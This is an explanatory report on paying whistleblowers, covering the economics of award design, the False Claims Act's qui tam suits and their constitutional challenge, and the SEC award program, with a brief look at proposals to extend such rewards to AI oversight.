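# Paying whistleblowers: the SEC award program, the False Claims Act and proposals for AI

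## How a reward program works and what an insider weighs

Under a whistleblower reward program, a government pays people whose information leads to successful enforcement of the law. In most programs the payment, called an award, is a percentage of the money the government collects. The United States has used such programs far more than any other country (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2019, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*). President Lincoln signed the best-known one, the False Claims Act, in 1863 to fight fraud by suppliers to the Union Army. Congress rebuilt the tax authority's program in 2006, and in 2010 it created one at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Some researchers now want to extend the idea to artificial intelligence. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) names domestic AI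 rules, export controls on AI chips and international agreements as areas where insiders could expose breaches.

### Why authorities depend on insiders

A government can find violations by employing investigators or by paying people who already know about them. Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, observes that someone other than the violator, such as an employee, a neighbour or a relative, almost always knows. Investigators take up labour that society could use elsewhere, whereas an award only transfers money. Givati concludes that paying informants is better than employing investigators so long as the risk of false reports is small.

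Insiders, people whose work gives them access to facts about an organisation that outsiders cannot easily get, also tend to have stronger evidence of wrongdoing. *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2005) examines price-fixing. Cartel members have to agree on output, market shares or sales territories and then check that everyone complies, which leaves evidence that a member can hand over. Outsiders see mostly prices, which prove little. The European Commission once inferred a cartel among wood-pulp producers from parallel price movements, and the European Court of Justice overturned the decision.

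Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied reported fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In healthcare, where the False Claims Act offers employees a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other sectors. Directors and auditors, whose job includes watching for fraud, played a negligible part. The sample was small, and healthcare differs from other sectors in ways besides the awards, so the gap can't be attributed to the awards alone.

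### Protection, payment and the right to sue

American law offers insiders three things, sometimes in the same statute. The first is protection from retaliation, which forbids an employer to punish someone for reporting, for instance by dismissal or demotion, and gives the victim a claim to reinstatement or compensation. The second is a payment scheme, which promises a share of the proceeds to someone who brings information to an agency, but leaves the agency alone to decide whether to act. The third is a private right to sue, which goes further. Under the False Claims Act, a private person, called the relator, can bring a *qui tam* suit on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery, and can continue the suit if the Department of Justice declines to take it over.

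At best, protection against retaliation puts insiders back where they stood before, and it often does less. Employers argue that they dismissed the whistleblower for poor performance, and courts struggle to establish that the report was the real cause. Confidentiality is of limited help, because most whistleblowers complain inside the organisation first and few people had access to the facts. Spagnolo and Nyreröd therefore regard awards as compensation for damage that nobody can properly quantify.

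The right to sue also guards against an agency's failure to act on a good tip. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) report in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that some legal scholars consider the SEC program too weak because whistleblowers cannot go to court on their own and the financial industry has several ways of influencing the SEC.

### The choices every program makes

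A program has to decide who may claim a reward. Most exclude the people who planned the violation, but the exact rules vary. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who exposed how the Swiss bank UBS helped Americans evade taxes, went to prison for his own part and still collected $104 million from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. The SEC, by contrast, excludes anyone with a criminal conviction related to the case. Lawyers and compliance staff are also a difficult case, because they learn of violations from companies that confide in them. Aubert and colleagues would bar company lawyers and internal ombudsmen for that reason.

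The information must also be original, meaning it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and is new to the authority, so that the government does not pay for information it already has.

A whistleblower is normally paid only after enforcement succeeds and money comes in. Some programs also set a minimum case size to spare their staff small claims. The minimum is $1 million at the SEC and $2 million in the main IRS program, while the False Claims Act has none. Awards range from 10 to 30% of the money collected at the SEC, and from 15 to 30% at the IRS and under the False Claims Act. Hungary's competition authority pays 1% of the fine, up to about €160,000, and Spagnolo and Nyreröd doubt that this is enough to persuade anyone who faces serious retaliation to report. The lower end of the range matters as well as the top, because without a guaranteed minimum an insider must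 rely on the agency's goodwill to be paid at all.

The SEC pays awards from a dedicated fund, using sanctions it collects from violators. The original American anti-money-laundering program relied on Congress to appropriate money for awards each year. Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) point out in *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* that the program's founding bill set aside no money for awards and guaranteed no minimum award.

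The remaining design choice is whether to keep a whistleblower's name confidential. The SEC and the IRS do, but the False Claims Act does not promise relators confidentiality.

### The insider's calculation

All these rules reach the insider as a single decision. Reporting is worthwhile if

p × a × C + m > L

where p is the chance that the report leads to successful enforcement, a is the award share, C is the money the government collects, m is the value the insider places on moral and other non-financial motives, and L is the expected personal loss from reporting.

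Suppose a purely self-interested insider expects to lose $2 million by reporting, and a successful report would pay 20% of the $50 million collected, or $10 million. If the chance of success is 5%, the expected award is $0.5 million, so the insider keeps quiet. The insider breaks even at a 20% chance of success. The break-even chance would be 40% if the share were 10%, and about 13% if it were 30%.

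Because p, a and C are multiplied together, an insider has no financial motive to report if any of them is zero. A generous percentage has no effect where the government collects no money, or where insiders believe the agency will ignore them. The insider bears L whether or not the report succeeds. L also tends to come early, while awards often take years, so a cautious person will want better odds than the formula implies.

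Beri and Baker give some idea of L and m. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and researched each one. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67% of the cases (the range reflects missing information), careers suffered in 43 to 57%, and four of the 30 people received death threats. At least 87% had a moral motive. Money partly motivated 27%, although awards were rarely available.

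Famous cases are overrepresented on the lists, and everyone on them did report, so we cannot use them to estimate how many insiders kept quiet. The high figure for moral motives is also what we would expect from the formula where no award is on offer, since only people whose m exceeds L will then come forward. A study by Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), which Beri and Baker cite, is more informative because it covered drug-industry whistleblowers who had filed *qui tam* suits and stood to collect a share. They still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, though people have reason to describe themselves that way. The formula assumes that m is independent of the award, but an offer of money might weaken the moral motive, an effect called crowding out.

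### How large the award should be

Economists have found reasons to limit the size of the award, even though the formula alone implies that a larger award always brings more reports. The simplest reason is that people could stage violations to collect the award. Suppose the fine for an offence is $10 million and the award is $12 million. One person could commit the offence and a friend could report it, leaving them $2 million to split after paying the fine. If the award were smaller than the fine, they would lose money. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* gives the condition for cartels: members cannot profit by taking turns to report if the award is no larger than the other members' combined fines. An award set as a percentage of the money collected automatically meets this condition.

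The rule does not cover violations that are profitable in themselves. Aubert and colleagues compare two firms that collude and never report, each with a chance ρ of an audit and a fine F, with two firms that collude and take turns reporting. Taking turns is more profitable once the award exceeds (1 − 2ρ)F. If the chance of an audit is 10%, the award must be more than 80% of the fine. They consider such schemes very unlikely, because executives can go to prison and an authority would notice repeated reports from the same industry. An award of 30% would in any case be well below that threshold.

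The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Designing Crime Bounties* that when the fine far exceeds the award, the violator can gain by paying the informant to stay silent. For bribery, Cooter and Garoupa (2014), in *A Disruption Mechanism for Bribes*, set the minimum award at the size of the bribe. An official who can collect an award larger than the bribe does better to confess, so the person paying the bribe can no longer trust the official.

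In the example above, a violator who expects to lose $50 million could easily pay one insider more than the $10 million award to stay silent. Buying silence gets harder as more people know about the violation. In the model of Aubert and colleagues, the firm must pay every informed employee the full value of the award, even if only the first to report can claim it. Silencing six employees would then cost $60 million, more than the firm expects to lose.

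Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, looks for the smallest award that still deters violations. In the paper's reasoning, a violator compares the gain from the violation with the sanction multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Someone who gains $10 million and risks a $50 million sanction will stop once that chance passes 20%. If the sanction is only $20 million, the chance has to pass 50%, and the government must pay more to make reports that likely. The award therefore has to rise with the ratio of gain to sanction. This can mean paying more for reports of minor violations than for reports of serious ones, because the law punishes minor violations lightly.

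The award must also rise with the insider's personal cost. Givati contrasts a young employee at a start-up, who has a career to lose, with a car worker close to retirement. The award must also be higher when true reports often fail. Rearranging the insider's formula gives the same two results, because the share a must exceed (L − m) / (p × C). When Givati wrote, neither the SEC's nor the IRS's regulations for setting the percentage took account of any of these factors.

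Givati's 2016 article identifies the award that is best for society as a whole, counting the whistleblower's suffering as a harm to society. That award rises with the suffering up to a point, then drops to zero, because beyond that point inducing someone to report the violation does more harm than tolerating it. The cut-off presumably depends on how harmful the violation is. If the violation endangers many people, it is hard to imagine suffering severe enough to justify offering nothing.

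Buccirossi and colleagues find that where retaliation is likely, nobody reports unless the award reaches a certain minimum. A larger award also tempts people to fabricate evidence, so the penalty for lying has to rise with it. Such a program depends on courts that can tell true reports from false ones, and the researchers conclude that award programs do not suit countries with weak institutions.

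Employers may also respond to very large awards by sharing less information with their staff. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, summarises a model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan in which managers who fear such an award do this, and reporting falls because employees no longer learn of the problems. The model is theoretical and uses no data, but the response seems plausible in organisations that already restrict access to information.

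### Why motives matter

Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, study insiders who receive no award. They ask how readily an agency should follow up tips and how harshly it should punish the violations it finds that way. The insiders may want to clear their conscience, do what is best for society, or make the employer suffer, and the best policy depends on the motive. Generally, the agency should set penalties below the maximum and pursue only some complaints, even when pursuit costs nothing.

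One reason is that m depends on the insider's motive. People who want to clear their conscience get their satisfaction from telling, whatever the agency does next. For someone who wants to stop the harm, m grows with p, since a report that leads nowhere stops nothing. For someone who wants revenge, m grows with the penalty, so heavier fines will attract more spiteful reports. The same reasoning should apply to the size of awards, though Heyes and Kapur's result does not cover it. It might cost an agency less to win over insiders who want to stop harm by investigating tips well than by paying more for them.

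### Detection and deterrence

A reward program can change how much existing wrongdoing the authorities discover, which is its detection effect. It can also change how much wrongdoing people commit, because they expect someone to report them, which is its deterrence effect. Deterrence is more valuable because a fraud that never happens needs no investigation or trial.

Deterrence and detection are both hard to measure, because nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden. Suppose companies commit 100 frauds a year and the authority finds 20. A new program deters 40 of them and raises the share found to half, so the authority now finds 30 out of 60. Its caseload has grown by half while fraud has fallen by 40%. An observer who sees only the caseload cannot tell this from a rise in fraud. Counting tips and awards does not solve the problem, because some cases would have come out anyway. A program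 that deterred all fraud would produce no reports, and in the simplest cartel models that Spagnolo surveys, the only cartels that report are those that formed before the program began.

Chao Tang and colleagues show in theory that the larger the bounty, the more a regulator can infer from the absence of a tip (summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST 2024).

Researchers work around the missing count by looking for traces that fraud leaves elsewhere. Amir, Lazar and Levi (2018) studied Israel's tax authority, which opened a hotline with rewards in February 2013. The hotline processed around 250 reports that year, paid two rewards and directly brought in a trivial amount of money. Yet tax collections rose significantly in the sectors where evasion was most likely, which suggests deterrence. But a large media campaign ran at the same time, so the study cannot separate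 the effect of the rewards from that of the publicity.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden crime, because the experimenter sees every illegal deal. Abbink and Wu (2017) had participants play a bribery game and found that amnesty and rewards for whistleblowers strongly deterred one-off deals. The effect weakened when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly, as colleagues usually do.

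## The False Claims Act: private suits for a share of the recovery

The False Claims Act makes people and companies liable if they knowingly claim money the federal government does not owe them, or knowingly avoid paying money they owe it. Under the original 1863 law, a private person who sued successfully on the government's behalf, known as a relator, kept half of what the defendant paid.

By the early 1940s some relators were copying the government's criminal indictments into civil suits and claiming half the recovery without having contributed any information. Congress responded in 1943 by barring suits based on information the government already had. It also limited the relator's share to 10% where the government took over the case and 25% where it did not. Courts applied the bar even to relators who had themselves reported the fraud to the government, and few people sued after that.

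Congress revived the suits in 1986. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), a paper from a business lobby, says the law's supporters expected that people who knew of fraud would not come forward and sue unless the law promised them something concrete. Congress therefore guaranteed relators a percentage of the recovery, raised damages from double to triple the government's loss, and barred employers from retaliating against employees who sued. Relators filed 31 suits in fiscal year 1987 and 548 in 1997, according to the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*.

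### How a suit proceeds

Relators may not represent themselves, so they must first find a lawyer. The lawyer usually works for a share of the award and will turn down a case that looks weak or too small to justify the work. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) treats the relator and lawyer as making one decision. It uses the insider's formula but adds the lawyer's time to the losses and leaves out the moral motives.

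The relator files the complaint in a federal court under seal and gives the Department of Justice a written account of the evidence. The seal keeps the suit secret from the public and the accused company, so investigators can work without alerting it. The law sets the seal at 60 days, but judges often extend it, sometimes for years.

After investigating, the Department either joins the suit and its lawyers take over, or it declines and the relator may carry on alone. The seal then lifts, and the company usually finds out who sued it. If the Department declines, it can still join later or ask the court to dismiss the case.

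To win, the relator or the Department must show that the fraud more likely than not took place, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. Few suits get that far, because defendants tend to settle clear cases and relators tend to drop weak ones. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, though one who comes forward or cooperates can often settle for less. The relator receives 15 to 25% of the recovery if the Department joined the suit and 25 to 30% if it did not.

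Suppose a hospital chain overcharges Medicare, the federal health insurance program for elderly and disabled people, by $10 million, and a billing clerk sues. Triple damages are $30 million, excluding penalties. If the Justice Department joins the suit and the clerk's share is 20%, the clerk receives $6 million and the government $24 million. If the clerk wins alone with a share of 28%, the clerk receives $8.4 million and the government $21.6 million. In both cases, the government recovers more than twice what it lost, even after paying the clerk.

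Whistleblowers who continue without the Department are entitled to a higher percentage but can expect much less money, because few of their suits succeed. Leder-Luis obtained Department records of 5,967 completed suits filed up to 2012. The Department had joined 27.5% of them, and 92% of those ended in a recovery. The same records imply a success rate of only about 9% among the suits it declined. At these rates, the clerk can expect about $5.5 million if the Department joins and less than $0.8 million if it declines. Before filing, the clerk cannot know which will happen, and the suit is worth about $2.1 million on average. Someone who expects to lose more than that by reporting has no financial reason to sue.

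The gap between 92% and 9% does not measure how much the Department's help is worth, because the Department picks the stronger cases. Many relators also give up once it declines, including some with good cases that would cost too much to pursue.

The clerk is also luckier than most relators. The median successful suit recovered $1.3 million and paid the relator about $229,000 before legal fees. The average payment was $3 million because a few cases were very large. The median suit took two and a half years from filing to closure.

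### What the suits bring in

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, relators filed 1,297 suits, a third more than the previous record of 980, set a year earlier. The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that settlements and judgments under the Act came to a record $6.9 billion, of which $5.7 billion concerned health care. Relators' suits accounted for $5.3 billion of the total, and the government's own cases for the rest.

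| | Department joined | Department declined |
|---|---|---|
| Relator's share under the law | 15–25% | 25–30% |
| Proportion of suits filed up to 2012 | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| Proportion of those ending in a recovery | 92% | about 9% |
| Settlements and judgments, 1987–2025 | $53.1 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Paid to relators, 1987–2025 | $8.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Settlements and judgments, 2025 | $3.1 billion | $2.3 billion |
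| Paid to relators, 2025 | $286 million | $44 million |

The 2025 figures make declined suits look far more productive than they usually are. Two judgments, $1.6 billion against the drug maker Janssen and $290 million against CVS Caremark, make up over 80% of that year's total for declined suits. Both companies had appealed and the government had collected nothing from either, according to *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, a review by the TAF Coalition, which supports whistleblowers. Before 2025, declined suits had brought in about a tenth of the money from relators' suits, even though the Department declines most of them.

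The appeals also help explain why relators received only 6% of the 2025 total, compared with 16% since 1987. They are only part of the explanation, because relators received 9% in the suits the Department joined. The Department pays a share only on the part of a settlement that stems from the relator's own claims. It also pays only on money it has collected, so a large settlement can appear in the statistics well before the award does.

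The tenth of the money that came from cases the government declined to take up is still substantial, at about $5.6 billion before 2025. This suggests that relators' right to continue alone corrects some of an agency's mistakes or makes up for its lack of staff. But most of what the government gains from relators comes from cases that they bring to its attention and it then takes up.

The number of suits has also become a less reliable measure of how many insiders come forward. The TAF Coalition reports that the Department attributes much of the recent growth to "data miners", who use AI to search public records for signs of fraud and have never worked for the companies they sue. Of the 317 additional suits in 2025, 221 concerned neither health care nor defence, the two fields that have traditionally produced most relators' cases.

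### Whether the money brings employees forward

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed a far larger share of frauds in health care than in other industries. They started from shareholder lawsuits against American companies with assets of more than $750 million. They removed suits that looked frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds, and read around 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. Of the frauds exposed by someone outside the company's management and board, employees exposed 17%, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%.

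Health care is a useful comparison because the False Claims Act pays only for frauds on the government. Much of the industry's revenue comes from public insurance, so a health care employee who discovers a fraud can often claim a share, while an employee of a retailer or software company usually can't.

The researchers tested other explanations for the gap. Employees in regulated industries might be more alert to wrongdoing, but those industries as a group did not have more employee whistleblowers. Employees might also see more of what executives do in companies with fewer layers of management. Having fewer layers did make a difference, but the health care effect remained. If awards attracted baseless accusations, health care should have had more frivolous shareholder suits, but it had fewer.

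The small sample size is a harder problem to address. The sample contains 27 employee whistleblowers, and only about five of those whose names are known had brought a *qui tam* suit. The three whose cases had been settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, far more than a typical relator can expect. The sample is also limited to frauds that came to light at large listed companies. If health care employees report sooner, or if staff can recognise Medicare fraud more easily than accounting fraud, the same gap could appear even if the money had no effect.

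Reporting fraud often harmed the employees' careers, which makes the financial motive more plausible. Of those who were named, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection against retaliation but offered no awards. The share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues take this as a sign that protection alone gave employees little reason to come forward. But the period after the law was short, and auditors became much more active at the same time, which would lower the employees' share even if just as many of them reported.

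A better test would vary the award while holding the industry constant. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos published such a test in 2021, using differences between federal appeals courts. These courts sometimes disagree about how to read the Act, and a ruling that makes it easier or harder for relators to collect applies only in the states the court covers. Where rulings had strengthened relators' incentives, people filed more suits, and the Department spent longer investigating them and joined and settled a larger proportion. These findings are evidence against the idea that more money mainly attracts worthless claims.

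Such rulings change both the legal obstacles a relator faces and the money at stake, so the result does not show what would happen if Congress only raised the percentage. It also concerns the number of suits, which is a poor measure of how much fraud there is. Researchers have used differences between states' own false claims laws to address that question more directly.

For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 relators who had sued drug companies. These relators put moral motives ahead of the money. The study covers only cases that the Justice Department joined and that produced a recovery. According to Bankhead (2010), the researchers warned that relators whose suits failed may have had worse experiences, and that interviewees may misremember.

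The interviews can be reconciled with the court rulings, because a relator who acts out of conscience may still need the prospect of an award to afford to come forward or to interest a lawyer. But the interviews, like the lists of famous whistleblowers, leave out everyone who kept quiet.

### Medicare spending after the suits

Leder-Luis examined whether the frauds stopped after relators exposed them. The study covers the four largest groups of Medicare suits traceable in the billing data. These suits settled for a total of $1.9 billion.

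To estimate what Medicare would have spent without each lawsuit, Leder-Luis built a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other spending that had grown along the same path before the suit. Spending on a fraud often rises in an unusual way, so the blend can also include spending from earlier or later years, shifted in time to line up. The estimated saving is the gap between this blend and actual spending over the five years after the suit, minus any rise in spending on substitute treatments.

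| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals inflated "outlier" payments for very costly patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| The maker of Botox promoted it for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Hospitals kept patients overnight for a back procedure that did not require it | $214 million | $281 million |
| Hospitals admitted patients who did not need to stay | $172 million | $1.2 billion |

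The four cases saved a total of $18.9 billion, about ten times the settlements, but nearly all of the savings came from the first case. The other three together saved about $1.5 billion, on settlements of about $1 billion. The Botox result is negative because regulators approved the drug for migraine about two months after the settlement, so doctors could keep prescribing it for one of the uses the relators had complained about.

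A change in Medicare's payment rule is a serious rival explanation for the outlier case. A relator sued the hospital company Tenet Healthcare in November 2002. The agency that runs Medicare, CMS (2003), discovered in 2002 that a few hundred hospitals were manipulating the formula, and in June 2003 it announced a new rule that closed the loophole for all of them. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, had sent a warning before the rule changed. Tenet had already said in January 2003 that it would cut its outlier payments from $65 million a month to $8 million, in line with what it expected the rule to require, according to California Healthline's *Tenet To Voluntarily Reduce Medicare Outlier Payments by $700 Million Per Year*.

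The suit may have helped prompt the reform, but Medicare would probably have fixed the formula anyway once it saw the bills. The $17.5 billion is therefore a better estimate of the value of ending the abuse than of the lawsuit's value.

The figure also depends on how fast the abuse would have grown without the suits. CMS put the improper payments at just over $2 billion in 2002, or a little over $10 billion over five years at that rate. When Leder-Luis assumed that spending in all four cases would have stayed flat without the suits, the estimated total saving fell from $18.9 billion to $5.6 billion.

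Even so, the suits look cheap for the government. Leder-Luis estimates that the Department, the courts and the inspector general's lawyers together spent at most $108.5 million on health care suits in 2018. The three smaller cases alone saved many times that amount, in addition to the settlements.

But these suits are some of the largest successes, and they account for only 7% of the money from health care settlements. Most health care suits recover nothing. Leder-Luis also measures only what particular suits achieved under the Act, so the study can't show how much fraud there would be without the Act, and it leaves out frauds that companies never attempted because they feared a relator.

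The study's model shows a weakness in the Act's rewards, because the award depends on what the government has already lost, while much of a suit's benefit comes from preventing future losses. A small fraud that would have continued for decades may not be worth a lawyer's time, even if stopping it would save a lot. A relator can also gain by waiting while the damages grow, though the risk that someone else will file first limits this. An insider who reports a danger before it has cost the government anything gets no award, because there is no recovery to share.

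### The constitutional challenge

In 2019 the physician Clarissa Zafirov sued her former employer, Florida Medical Associates, and other defendants, alleging that they had inflated their Medicare payments. The Justice Department declined to join, and she continued alone. The defendants argued that the Constitution does not allow her to do so, citing three clauses of Article II, which deals with the president's powers. Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Landmark Constitutional Challenge* sets out the argument from the defence's side.

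The Appointments Clause sets out how the government must appoint its officers, who include anyone holding a continuing office with significant authority. The Vesting Clause gives executive power to the president, and the Take Care Clause requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The defendants argued that a relator does executive work by enforcing federal law on the government's behalf, although nobody in the government chose her to do it.

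On September 30, 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle accepted the Appointments Clause argument. She was the first federal judge to declare the *qui tam* provisions unconstitutional, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Battle Continues*. Her ruling drew on concerns that Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett had noted in an earlier Supreme Court case. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a single judge in her district has reached this conclusion twice.

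The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, threw out the ruling on September 1, 2026. All three judges agreed that relators are not officers, because a relator's role lasts for only one lawsuit and is not a continuing position. The Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had already rejected the same challenge, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), but appeals courts had last considered it more than 20 years earlier.

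The decision leaves open the harder question of how much control the government retains over relators. Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* points out that the hearing kept returning to this question but the judgment hardly deals with it. Control matters most under the Vesting and Take Care Clauses, and the Eleventh Circuit sent both arguments back to the district court.

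Defenders of the Act can point out that the Department may take over any suit or ask a judge to dismiss it, and that the First Congress passed *qui tam* laws. Critics can answer that when the Department declines to take over a suit, a private person with a financial stake decides which arguments to make and which witnesses to call. The history seems to favour the relators, but several Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the critics' view, so the outcome is uncertain.

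Other constitutional challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. The Supreme Court could also take up Zafirov's case. This is less likely while the appeals courts agree and part of the case is undecided, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge*.

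None of these arguments would apply to an award that an agency pays for a tip. Someone who reports a fraud to the SEC does not sue anybody. SEC officials decide whether to investigate, whom to charge and when to settle, and the whistleblower later receives money under rules set by Congress. The whistleblower has supplied information, as witnesses and informants have always done, and has not exercised any of the government's power.

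Anyone designing a new program therefore has to weigh the right to sue, which protects insiders if an agency ignores them, against the risk that a court will strike it down. Losing that right would affect far more than the suits that relators pursue alone. Relators also filed the suits that the Department joined, which have produced $53 billion since 1987, and without the right to sue, the government would need another way to persuade those people to come forward.

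## The SEC program since 2011: rules, payments and delays

In December 2008 the fund manager Bernard Madoff admitted that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC had missed it for years, even though Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a competing firm, had been sending the agency evidence since 2000. Madoff's staff, several of whom later went to prison, kept quiet. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, counts the affair among the reasons Congress put a whistleblower program into the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled financial regulation after the financial crisis.

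The Senate committee behind the program wrote that insiders who tell the truth risk "career suicide", and it wanted awards large enough to make up for that risk (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). The SEC adopted its rules in May 2011 and set up an Office of the Whistleblower to run the program.

Awards address only part of what went wrong in the Madoff case. They give employees an incentive to report fraud, but Markopolos reported Madoff without that incentive, and the SEC failed to act on what he sent. Attracting more tips makes that problem worse unless the agency also gets better at sorting them. Much of the criticism since 2011 has been about how the SEC handles the tips it receives.

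### From tip to payment

Anyone can submit a tip through the SEC's website or on a paper form, even if they never worked for the company they are reporting. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous if they file through a lawyer, but they must give the SEC their names before it pays them. Staff sort the tips and pass the promising ones to the enforcement division, which may open an investigation or use the information in an existing one.

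If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and the whistleblower has 90 days to apply for an award. Staff then issue a preliminary decision, which the applicant can contest, and the commissioners make the final one. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), lawyers from the whistleblower office, the enforcement division and the general counsel's office take part in the review. An applicant who gets nothing can appeal to a federal court.

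The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists the usual reasons for refusing an award. Some applicants came forward only after investigators had approached them. Others had no original information or never gave any to the SEC. The SEC also refuses an award if its enforcement staff did not use the tip, which is harder for an insider to foresee because it depends on decisions inside the agency.

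The award of 10 to 30% also applies to money that other authorities collect in related cases. If several people helped, they share the award. The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, which takes in sanctions that the SEC has not set aside for harmed investors, so awards do not reduce those investors' compensation.

Suppose the SEC orders a company to pay $50 million, but the company has spent most of its money and the SEC collects only $12 million. The award will be between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. An insider who counted on 30% of the $50 million would have expected $15 million. After paying a lawyer who charges 35%, the insider would keep at most about $2.3 million. If the SEC later collects more, the insider gets the same percentage of that too.

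The SEC sometimes grants an award but pays nothing because it has collected no money in the case. This happened in September 2025 to a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and documents, and saved SEC staff a lot of time.

Investors can also recover money in ways that the SEC does not count. Financial Advisor's *SEC Payouts to Whistleblowers Plummet Despite Record Surge in Tips* describes two whistleblowers, McPherson and Barr, who reported a fraud at a company that later went bankrupt. A bankruptcy court eventually returned about $1 billion to investors, but the SEC decided that the two men were not entitled to any of it, and they challenged the decision in a federal appeals court.

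SEC awards depend on the sanctions collected, and the worst frauds often leave the company insolvent. An insider at a firm like Madoff's, where most of the money is gone, may therefore have less to gain than one who reports a smaller violation at a rich bank.

### How the SEC sets the percentage

Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if that amount is $5 million or less. The presumption does not apply to people who took part in the wrongdoing, waited unreasonably long to report it or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. The SEC can also pay less if the whistleblower gave only limited help, or if a full award would be against the public interest.

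Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes a typical case. The whistleblower promptly reported an ongoing investment scheme and supplied key nonpublic documents. The SEC found no reason to reduce the award and paid 30%.

In larger cases the commissioners pay more for information that was important to the case and for help during the investigation, such as explaining transactions or finding witnesses. They also pay more if the case is especially valuable to law enforcement, for instance because investors are still losing money or the evidence is abroad. Whistleblowers don't have to report the problem inside the company first, but doing so can raise the percentage.

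The SEC lowers an award if the whistleblower delayed reporting, was involved in the wrongdoing or interfered with internal reporting. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay, four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, and none for interference. The penalty for delay addresses a weakness of the False Claims Act, which lets a relator gain by waiting while the damages grow.

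The presumption fits the insider's formula, because a smaller case needs a higher percentage to cover the same personal loss. It also makes the percentage much easier to predict. But the cut-off means that a whistleblower can receive less when the SEC collects more. A 30% award reaches $5 million when the SEC collects about $16.7 million. If the SEC collects $20 million, the presumption no longer applies, and a 20% award would pay $4 million. At the 10% minimum, the SEC would have to collect $50 million for the whistleblower to receive $5 million.

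Above the cut-off, the SEC cannot reduce the percentage just because the award would be large. This matters to senior executives, who have the most to lose by reporting and are likely to know about the largest cases.

### Agreements that silence employees

An award is no use to someone who has signed away the right to report. Rule 21F-17, one of the 2011 rules, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

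The SEC does not have to show that an agreement silenced anybody. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that many of the SEC's cases rested on the possibility that an agreement would discourage a report. In the first such case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that threatened employees with dismissal if they discussed internal investigations with outsiders without permission from KBR's lawyers. The SEC knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from reporting. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over settlements that barred clients from contacting the SEC on their own initiative.

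The SEC also applies the rule to severance agreements that allow departing employees to report but make them give up any award. Such a clause removes the financial incentive to report.

Rule 21F-17 usefully complements awards because it applies before anyone has reported anything, whereas protection against retaliation helps only after an employer has punished someone. But the rule covers only reports to the SEC about securities law, so it does not help an employee who wants to warn another agency about a different danger, such as one in AI development.

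### What the program has paid

The program started slowly. By 2015 the SEC had paid $54 million to 22 people. Platt (2023), in *Going Dark(er)*, quotes later SEC reports that put the total at about $562 million by 2020 and more than $1.1 billion by 2021. By September 2024 it had passed $2.2 billion, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Two years later, the total is about $2.4 billion.

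In the year to September 2026, the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million. These are the newest figures, and they come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), a summary by a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Number of awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $229 million | 103 | $2.2 million |
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
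| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
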